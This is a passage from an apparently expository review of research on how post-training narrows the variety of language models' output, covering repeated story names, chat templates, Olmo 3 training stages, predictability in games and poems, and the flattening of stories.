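Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace the repetition in models' stories back to the training data. They asked four models for a story 5,000 times each, with five wordings of the request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and seven jobs, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories.

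Olmo 3's training data is public, so the researchers could check whether the model had copied words common in it. This table shows how often some of the words appear per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Fiction in post-training data | The models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| clockmaker | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 108 |
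| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training fiction than in novels, but Elias is still 46 times as common in the models' stories as in that fiction. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. That share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data.

This is consistent with a few favoured stories having a large effect. By the formula, a type of story that starts at 1% would reach about 50% at β = 0.1 if its reward were 0.46 higher than every other story's. A story's reward would then matter more than how often it appears in the data.

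But Hamilton and Mimno did not show that these stories caused the habit. In the DPO data, they counted only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not push the model towards lighthouses. They also did not retrain a model without the 3,053 stories. They speculate that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content that appear in many other post-training stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice, but they leave this for future work. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) overstates their result by calling it an "end-to-end attribution" of the habit to its source documents.

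### The chat template

Software usually wraps a request to a chat model in a template, which adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model saw these markers throughout post-training, so they may trigger the habits it learned there.

Yun, An and colleagues (*The Price of Format*, 2025) gave five small chat models the same requests with the full chat template and as plain text. The models' answers were more varied with plain text in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, removing the template doubled the average distance between the meanings of its answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. Raising the temperature increased variety much less with the template than without it.

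But removing the template has a drawback. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B once with a template and once without. The table shows variety (the average distance in meaning) on two story tasks and accuracy on two tests.

| Model | Short stories | Longer stories | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | not reported | 26.2% | 18.0% |
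| Trained and used with the template | 0.36 | 0.42 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| Trained with the template, used without it | 0.47 | 0.55 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Trained and used without a template | 0.40 | 0.53 | 43.6% | 31.4% |

When the researchers removed the template from a model trained with one, its accuracy on both tests fell slightly below that of the base model. Much of the extra variety in the five-model comparison may therefore come from undoing post-training, which also removes its benefits. Some may also come from answers that wander off the subject, since these increase the distance in meaning too.

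The model trained without a template is a better test of the format's effect. It was at least as accurate as the one trained with the template. Its longer stories were clearly more varied and its short stories only slightly more varied, but its book recommendations were less varied. Removing the template therefore reduces the narrowing on some tasks, but some narrowing remains even in a model fine-tuned without one.

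## Which training stage loses the variety, and how much of the loss is removal of errors?

In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed more variety than any other training stage. Removing wrong answers accounted for almost all of the loss on one coding test but very little of it on a test of following instructions. Karouzos and colleagues found this by comparing 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks.

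### Three ways to train one base model

One of the 13 versions is the base model. The other twelve belong to three lines of training:

- The reasoning line (three models) went through SFT on two other models' reasoning and answers, then DPO and RL.
- The instruction line (three models) went through the same kinds of stage but learned to answer directly. Its SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT model, not from the base model.
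- The RL-only line (six models) skipped SFT and DPO. Its models earned rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix of tasks, and two of them trained for longer than the rest.

The tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested questions of value. Each model answered each request sixteen times at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers deleted any reasoning text and measured variety as 1 minus the average pairwise similarity of the final answers.

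The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. The last two columns give accuracy on a single attempt at GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit).

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | | 100% | 56% | 45% |
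| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% | 93% | 79% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% | 80% | 82% |
| RL only | | | −7 | 93% | 50–61% | 46–60% |

In the instruction line, variety fell to 38% of the base model's after the first round of SFT and recovered to 62% after the second, a net loss of 38 points. DPO then lowered it to 39%, removing almost all of what the second round had restored.

DPO removed little variety from the reasoning line, probably because little was left. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not the level it ends at, since both lines finished with about a third of the base model's variety. The evidence for a common end point is weak, however, because both lines went through the same first round of SFT.

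The averages also combine tasks with very different results. On CRUXEval, where a model must predict a program's output, SFT lowered the instruction line's variety by 9 points and DPO lowered it by 63. On GSM8K, DPO raised it by 21 points and RL then lowered it by 37.

The RL-only models kept most of their variety, but most of them changed little. Their GSM8K scores range from slightly below the base model's to slightly above it. The model rewarded for following instructions improved most on IFEval, from 45% to 60%, but was still about 20 points behind the other two lines. These results don't show that RL would preserve variety in a model it had made as accurate as the others.

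The shared temperature of 0.6 has little effect on this result. The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and using 0.6 instead reduced its variety by about 11%. The gap between the base model and the finished models would therefore be a little wider if the base model ran at its recommended settings.

### Whether the reasoning text causes the narrowing

A model that reasons before it answers might settle on one answer because its reasoning always takes the same route. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting such models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so the models went straight to the answer.

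Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a coding test, but variety changed little on most tasks. For the finished reasoning model, variety changed by less than 0.06 on 12 of the 15 tasks, compared with the base model's average of 0.32.

The three exceptions are the summarisation tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, variety rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The paper overlooks these results when it states that suppressing the reasoning never restored variety, but the summaries also became much worse. A model judge preferred them to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it.

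Apart from those summaries, the narrowing seems to be in the model's weights, and users can't undo it by turning off the reasoning. However, the models never learned to answer with an empty reasoning section, so the test puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

### Separating errors from narrowing

On the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On GSM8K, variety among all answers falls from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished reasoning model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it falls from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the drop (0.085/0.121) is therefore a loss of variety among correct answers, and the other 30% comes from removing errors.

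The next table gives the share of the fall that is real narrowing. The middle column has the paper's stated figures, and the last column repeats the GSM8K calculation for the finished reasoning and instruction models, using the paper's published scores.

| Test | Narrowing, as stated | Narrowing, calculated for the finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% | 91–95% |
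| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62–65% |
| Coding problems (HumanEval) | under 10% | about 10% (instruction line only) |

The small differences between the columns may come from how the researchers averaged over models. The MBPP figure looks like a mistake, because the scores imply that 38% is roughly the share of the loss due to removing errors. With that corrected, HumanEval is the only one of the six tests where most of the loss came from removing errors.

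The HumanEval result is also the least reliable. With sixteen attempts per problem, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once. The method needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's figure covers only a few easy problems, while the finished models' figures cover nearly all 164. Some HumanEval text also appears in Olmo 3's post-training data, with an overlap of up to 30%, so the finished models may have seen some of the solutions.

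One RL-only model, trained for longer on code, raised its first-attempt score on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct answers were less varied (0.07) than those of the base model (0.12) or the instruction model (0.09). This loss is visible only when the variety of correct answers is measured separately.

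Even where narrowing accounts for most of the loss, the loss can be small. The base model's correct GSM8K solutions had an effective number of only 1.7, and those of most post-trained models had between 1.3 and 1.6. There was little variety to lose because a school mathematics problem often has one obvious method.

### What the loss costs when a user asks again

Sampling many answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's score from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to the reasoning model's 93%. The reasoning model had less room to improve, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about variety.

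It is better to compare two models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the reasoning model without its reasoning and an RL-only model both scored about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-only model's correct solutions were twice as varied, and voting across several attempts raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the reasoning model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the more varied correct solutions. But voting counts only final answers, so different solutions that reach the same answer can't affect the result directly. More likely, the RL-only model's wrong answers were also more scattered, which made it easier for the right answer to get the most votes.

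Repetition also lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. TruthfulQA is a test built from questions that many people get wrong, and voting lowered every model's score on it. The reasoning model's score fell from 8.6% to 6.9%. When a model repeats a misconception in most of its sixteen answers, the vote discards the few correct ones.

On HumanEval, where a user can run each program to see if it works, the instruction model solved fewer problems than the reasoning model on the first attempt (81% against 88%) but more within sixteen attempts (98.2% against 95.7%).

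### Stories

The base model's output varied most when it wrote stories. Sixteen stories written for the same prompt had a Vendi score, or effective number of distinct stories, of 6.9. This table shows how the score changed through training and how often a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred each model's story to the base model's.

| Model | Effective stories in sixteen | Preferred to the base model |
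|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | |
| Reasoning line after SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Reasoning line, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruction line after SFT | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruction line, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL only (six models) | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

SFT brought most of the improvement in quality and most of the loss of variety. The later stages made the stories slightly better and slightly more alike. The RL-only models, which had no reward for creative writing, scored almost exactly the same as the base model on both measures.

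Karouzos and colleagues could not tell how much of this loss was removal of errors and how much was narrowing, but the judge's verdicts suggest that a good part was removal of errors. The judge preferred the finished model's story 97% of the time, so many of the base model's stories were probably rambling or unrelated to the prompt. Such stories raise the effective number but are no use to a reader.

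But the judge only chose the better of two stories, and a worse story can contain a better idea, so the verdicts don't show how many of the base model's plots were worth keeping. Model judges may also prefer familiar text, as human raters seem to. If so, the 97% partly reflects the same preference that narrowed the stories.

A different measure shows a smaller loss of variety. It uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from two stories agree or contradict each other, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements. The base model scored 1.16, the reasoning model 1.12 and the instruction model 1.02. The finished models' stories therefore still describe different events, even though their overall meaning is much more alike. However, the classifier compares sentences by their position in the story, and two stories of the same kind could easily contradict each other in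 their details.

The loss was about as severe on questions about values. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, both lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety. The study can't show which opinions disappeared, because it measures how much the answers vary, not which viewpoints they express.

### An earlier study that blamed reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 results seem to conflict with the best-known earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RL from human ratings. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RL, the summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning than after SFT, though a measure based on detecting contradictions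 between them showed no real difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model, so their study can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The SFT data also differed, since the LLaMA model learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts and their summaries, while Olmo 3's reasoning line learned to imitate two models. If the SFT examples are varied, a model can still have plenty of variety when it reaches RL, so the loss shows up during RL. This would fit Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the training data determine when variety disappears.

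The older study also tested using the reward model to choose answers without training on its scores. In this method, called best-of-16, the SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post and the reward model picks one. The chosen summaries scored better than the RL model's, and across different posts they were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. How the reward model scores summaries therefore can't fully explain why the RL model's summaries of different posts became more alike, and some of the loss must come from training on the rewards.

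Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries. By the formula for the ideal model, a stronger penalty should keep more of the original variety, so this result is further evidence that real training does not reach the ideal model.

Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in variety, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. The choice of measure also matters when comparing training stages. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its complete outputs.

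### Whether the loss does any harm

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety is harmless. They say post-training suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful answers and combines in one longer answer the information that the base model would spread over several.

One example is a question about which medicine to take for a cold. One of the base model's answers recommends common painkillers, one suggests a hot bath and rest, one warns against antibiotics, and one is a fragment of computer code listing doses. The chat model's answer is a long list that includes painkillers, rest and fluids and says that antibiotics won't help. A user who asked the chat model twice would get nearly the same answer both times, but the first would already contain most of the useful advice.

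To test this more widely, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how helpful each piece of the base model's output was, then checked whether the chat model's answers covered it. The chat model covered most of the helpful pieces, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful. On questions with conflicting evidence, the chat model's answers were more likely to present both sides.

Lake and colleagues claim that post-training replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism, two ideas from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers are spread in the same way as those of some group of people, and Overton pluralism if a single answer sets out the whole range of reasonable views.

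This exchange suits requests for advice or information. It helps much less when a user wants one story, because a single story can't serve both a reader who wants a heist and one who wants a ghost story. In the toy case, a chat model could list all four metaphors every time, but someone who needs one line for a poem would still have to choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* limits Overton pluralism to long answers and suggests that short ones may need a different standard.

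Even on questions of opinion, single answers leave out many viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,208 people, representative of the US population, on 60 questions and measured how well the answers of eight models represented their viewpoints. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means that every viewpoint is represented. This doesn't contradict Lake and colleagues, who compared chat models with base models rather than with people. A chat model could preserve everything useful that its base model tended to write and still miss many views that people hold.

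Lake and colleagues also asked whether post-training adds anything. They gave base models example exchanges and brief hints about what an answer should contain, and the resulting answers were as similar to the chat model's answers as the chat model's answers were to one another. Post-training therefore seems to select from what the base model can already write. Whether this selection is harmless depends on the task, as Karouzos and colleagues also conclude.

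### Can any model avoid errors and keep every good answer?

Theoretical computer scientists study the conflict between errors and variety in a much simpler setting. *Language Generation in the Limit*, a talk abstract from the Fields Institute, a Canadian mathematics centre, describes it as a game. An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. The adversary then reveals valid strings one at a time, and the learner must produce valid strings it has not yet seen. The learner has validity if it eventually stops making errors, and breadth if it can produce all the remaining valid strings. Errors correspond to hallucination, and a lack of breadth corresponds to mode collapse.

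Validity alone is always achievable when the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But for most such lists of candidates, a large class of learners, including models trained to predict the next token, cannot achieve both validity and breadth.

Suppose, for example, that the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all but one, and the learner doesn't know which. If 17 has not appeared, it may be invalid, or the adversary may not have reached it yet.

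A learner willing to produce every unseen number will keep making errors if, say, 17 is invalid. A cautious learner could always avoid the smallest number it has not seen. If exactly one number is invalid, it will eventually avoid only that number and make no more errors. But if every number is valid, it will always be avoiding a valid one.

No cleverer strategy avoids this problem. The adversary can withhold 17 until the learner excludes only 17, as it should if 17 is invalid, then reveal 17 and withhold 23, and so on forever. Every number eventually appears, so all of them were valid, but the learner repeatedly made the mistake of excluding one.

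The learner can avoid this problem if it also sees examples labelled as invalid. It can then produce every number not yet labelled invalid, and if 17 is invalid, it will eventually see that label. This lets it achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates that can be numbered. Post-training provides similar negative examples, such as rejected answers in DPO pairs and failed programs in RL, so in principle feedback could remove a model's errors without narrowing its range of good answers.

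Several things limit how far these results apply to chat models:

- Breadth concerns which strings a model can produce, however rarely. The toy chat model, which picks "tide" 2% of the time, has full breadth, although most users would say it repeats itself.
- The theory counts a learner as failing if it leaves out a single valid string, which no user would notice.
- The results describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, and the impossibility result depends on how awkward the list of candidates is. They don't predict how much variety a real model will lose.
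- The learner's examples are all valid, whereas a base model learns from text that contains mistakes.
- A rejected answer in a DPO pair is often only worse than the other one, so it is a much less reliable signal than a string labelled invalid.

The theory therefore doesn't explain why Olmo 3's stories became more alike. It does imply that a model trained on reliable examples of bad answers can avoid them without losing good ones.

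## Why can an accurate model write dull text?

An accurate model can write dull text because accuracy tests check one answer at a time, and because some of the tendencies that make answers correct also make prose predictable. For example, an unexpected step in a mathematics solution is usually a mistake, so training makes such steps rarer, even though an unexpected step in a story may be what keeps people reading.

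People who call AI writing dull may mean that the model gives every user much the same story, which a reader can only notice by comparing many stories. They may also mean that a single story is flat, with an even pace, muted emotions and a point that is spelled out.

### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

West and Potts compared accuracy with unpredictability in five versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat model, and three models from the public Tulu 3 recipe. Of those three, one used SFT, one used DPO, and one used SFT, DPO and RL together.

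Like the Meta model, the three Tulu versions tended to answer 7 when asked for a random number. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, though by a much smaller margin, and people favor it too, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. Raising the temperature didn't fix this. Even when the tuned 8-billion-parameter models were at least as uncertain overall as the base model, their numbers were less evenly spread, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

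This kind of habit makes a model lose more rounds in the games. The opponent is the program from the first section. In rock paper scissors, it plays against the model's most likely move, and in hide-and-seek, it searches the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost, over 500 games of ten rounds.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
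|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, though it was still far from random. The SFT version came second in three of them. The tuned models also became more predictable after winning or drawing a round than after losing one, as people often do.

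West and Potts then compared these results with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests. Models with higher leaderboard scores tended to do worse at the games and at producing random numbers. But all the models come from one base family, so the pattern mostly reflects the difference between tuned and untuned models. It doesn't show that a model must become more predictable to become more accurate.

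Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, but a related gap has grown in newer models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-trained models were nearly always worse at this than their base models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average gap was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small and concern choices in experiments, not prose. Extra certainty alone doesn't explain them, because a tuned model that only exaggerated people's most common choice would still pick it as often as the base model does. The tuned models picked it less often.

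### Pleasant poems and original poems

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest among three of the 70-billion-parameter models. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and the researchers randomly picked five per model and topic. People recruited online compared the poems in pairs. Some chose the more original poem, others the more pleasant one, and others the one they preferred. The table shows how many of the four topics each model won on each question.

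| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The winning original poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends with a command to the brain to wake up. But one of the tuned models begins all five of its poems about sleep with the word "Softly" and uses only two opening lines across its five coffee poems. Its poems resemble each other, and each one is also conventional.

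Preference had a modest correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). This fits the typicality bias described earlier.

The contest is too small to settle much. There were 720 comparisons, 60 for each topic and question, and each poem appeared in only about eight of those 60. If the three models were equally likely to win, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 tries. The result is probably not luck, but it covers only four topics, one family of models and very short poems.

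### Predictable sentences

A model's predictability can also be measured within a single text. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 open-weight models the opening of a published story and had each one write the next sentence. Sui then measured how surprising that sentence and the author's were under the model's own predictions. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising. The gap was wider for post-trained models than for base models, and wider for stories from *The New Yorker* than for stories from writing workshops.

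A model's own sentences score as unsurprising under that model because it generated them. Sui mainly relies on measures that correct for this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) instead uses an unrelated base model to measure surprise. The study collected 1,389 very short stories from two open model families at each stage of post-training. The tuned models' stories were less surprising per token than those of their own family's base model, by 7% to 9% in OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% in Zephyr. Almost all of the drop came at SFT.

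Sui argues that developers train models to avoid uncertain outputs because this reduces factual errors, and that the same training removes the ambiguity that literature depends on. Sui's experiments show the gap but don't isolate its cause. Sui also found that more uncertain writing tended to get higher quality scores, though the gains shrank at the extremes.

Predictable, dull text can still be hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares AI writing in chats, code work and essays with the same text after machine translation into Japanese and back. It finds that most of the leading models overuse rare word sequences and constructions that take readers more effort. In the Olmo family, this overuse grows from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model.

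### How post-training flattens a story

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tried to measure flatness at the level of the story. They cut off human-written stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four OLMo models of 32 billion parameters finish them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RL. They then compared each ending with the author's own. The stories came from three sources:

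- 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories from guided writing workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish

The first measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. Li and colleagues turned each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Suppose the distances are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in one passage, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in another, which dwells on something and then jumps. Both total 4, but the first passage scores 0 and the second 0.87.

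For the *New Yorker* stories, the original endings scored 0.105 for unevenness. The base model's endings were 8% less uneven, the SFT model's 15%, and the DPO and RL models' 22%. The finished model's average step was slightly longer than in the original endings, so its stories still move, but at a steadier pace. More than a third of the final gap was already present in the base model. Training may not explain all of the further drop in the SFT model, because that model, unlike the base model, also received its request in a chat format.

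The second measure is emotion. A classifier labelled every sentence, with these results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Emotion in the sentence | Authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote melodrama, while the finished model wrote something closer to a report. Sadness and warmth changed much less after SFT, so the model mainly lost the emotions that create tension.

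The third measure is style, again using embeddings. Across different stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did, and the finished model's varied about half as much as the human authors'. When the models continued the same story five times, the finished model had about 40% of the base model's spread, so comparing one model with hundreds of authors may not fully explain its lack of variety. The finished model also hardly adapted its style to the source. The largest difference in style between two human sources was 0.61, while the largest difference between the model's endings for those sources was 0.01 on the same scale.

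Post-training might simply be making the model more professional, since editors also cut melodrama and make a style consistent. Li and colleagues reject this explanation. They fairly point out that the finished model moves furthest from *The New Yorker*, the source with the most professional editing. They also argue that the finished model ends up further from human levels of emotion than the base model was, but their own numbers don't support this. The base model was 27 percentage points above the human writers on conflict, and the finished model was 12.5 points below. The finished model was also closer on surprise, and the two were equally far away on neutral sentences.

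Results from other model families weaken that argument further. In the *New Yorker* stories, 41% of the authors' sentences showed conflict, surprise or curiosity. Tuning lowered the share from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen 2.5 32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma 3 12B. All three tuned models scored slightly below the authors, but closer to them than their base models did. The fall in topic unevenness is better evidence of flattening, because topic unevenness moves away from the human level at every stage in OLMo and also falls in all three other families.

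There is no evidence yet that readers notice these changes. The study did not test any readers, and a fall in unevenness from 0.105 to 0.081 may be hard to notice.

### Tidy plots

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the narrative choices in longer stories of about 5,000 words. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five newer models. Two were open-weight (DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5), and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model then answered 304 questions about each of the 61,608 stories.

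| Feature of the story | Human authors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| The main character is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

Several of these habits are useful when answering a question, because a good explanation states its point, follows one thread and leaves nothing unresolved. Chat models may carry these habits over from helpful answers into fiction, but Russell and colleagues didn't include base models in their comparison, so they can't show that post-training is responsible.

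Better wording doesn't remove these habits. After Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwriting, a classifier using only narrative choices could still separate them from human stories almost as well as before (93.9 out of 100, down from 95.5).

The same default choices also make stories resemble one another. The five models' stories lay close together, and DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi were the hardest to tell apart. Human stories were about a fifth more spread out than the average model's. Russell and colleagues also found that the human story was the rarest of the six versions for 58% of prompts, compared with the 17% expected by chance. This is partly because five of every six stories in the collection came from models, so a typical AI story had many more near neighbours. The human stories also came from thousands of sources, while all of a model's stories came from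 one.

### Why each story can still be good

If a hundred people each ask the toy chat model for a metaphor about time, about 90 of them get the river. The river is a good metaphor, and a reader who sees only one answer can't tell that most of the others are the same.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this split in an experiment where 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. They rated creativity as novelty and usefulness. Usefulness meant whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

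Compared with people writing alone, writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness. Readers also found their stories better written and more enjoyable. The gains went mostly to people who had done worst on an earlier creativity test, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

But stories in both AI groups resembled others in their group more than the human-only stories resembled each other. The increase was small, 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point similarity scale, although the scores of all the human-only stories spanned only about 8 points. Readers could rate a story as more novel even though the stories as a whole were less varied, because each reader saw only six stories, two on any topic, and judged novelty against what they already knew.

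Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI and so has no reason to stop, but as more writers use it, the stories as a whole become less varied.

The narrowing is also easy to miss early on. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for it. (This is a different Nguyen from the first author of the min-p paper.) Let x be the share of people who use the AI. Pick two texts at random. The chance that both come from AI users is x², the chance that neither does is (1 − x)², and the chance that exactly one does is 2x(1 − x). So:

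variety = (1 − x)² × variety among people alone + x² × variety among AI users + 2x(1 − x) × average difference between the two groups

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people's texts differ by 0.8 on average, two AI users' texts differ by 0.2, and a text from each group differ by 0.8. If x is the share of people using the AI, variety (the average difference between any two texts) is 0.8 − 0.6x². When a tenth of people use the AI, variety falls from 0.8 to 0.794, which no one would notice. It falls to 0.65 when half of them use it and to 0.2 when everyone does. Average quality, by contrast, rises by the same amount with each new user.

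The main experiments used an open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, for short stories and inventive scientific hypotheses. In both tasks, quality rose and variety fell as more people copied or edited the model's text. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 covered only hypotheses and let people choose whether to accept help. The table compares each group as a whole with people working without AI.

| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time spent |
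|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The kind of help that saved the most time and produced the best answers also reduced variety the most. Only 50 people were offered each kind of help, and most answers had only one rater, so the smaller differences in quality may be noise.

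When a model writes fiction alone, its range can narrow a great deal. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote for different countries. Any one of these stories might be pleasant, but most had the same plot, in which someone from a small town solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event.

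### The case for the tuned model

Much of what post-training removes is worth removing. The base model in Li and colleagues' study was more emotional and more erratic than any human source. For stories written by Olmo 3 7B, a model judge preferred the post-trained model's version to the base model's 97% of the time.

Unusual wording often isn't creative. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgements of passages by people and models. The more a phrase departed from existing text, the more likely they were to call it creative, but about 91% of the phrases in the most novel quarter still didn't seem creative to them. In passages by open-source models, but not in those by people, more novel phrases also tended to fit their context worse. If creativity requires both novelty and usefulness, as Doshi and Hauser define it, making a model's wording more novel isn't enough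 to make it creative.

Ordinary readers often like conventional text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers compared passages by expert human writers with passages that AI models wrote from instructions and examples. On writing quality, their odds of choosing the AI passage were 1.8 times their odds of choosing the human one. Among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, the odds favoured the human passage by about eight to one. Prose that looks flat to a trained reader can look well written to others, so a developer who asks the general public will get little warning that it is dull.

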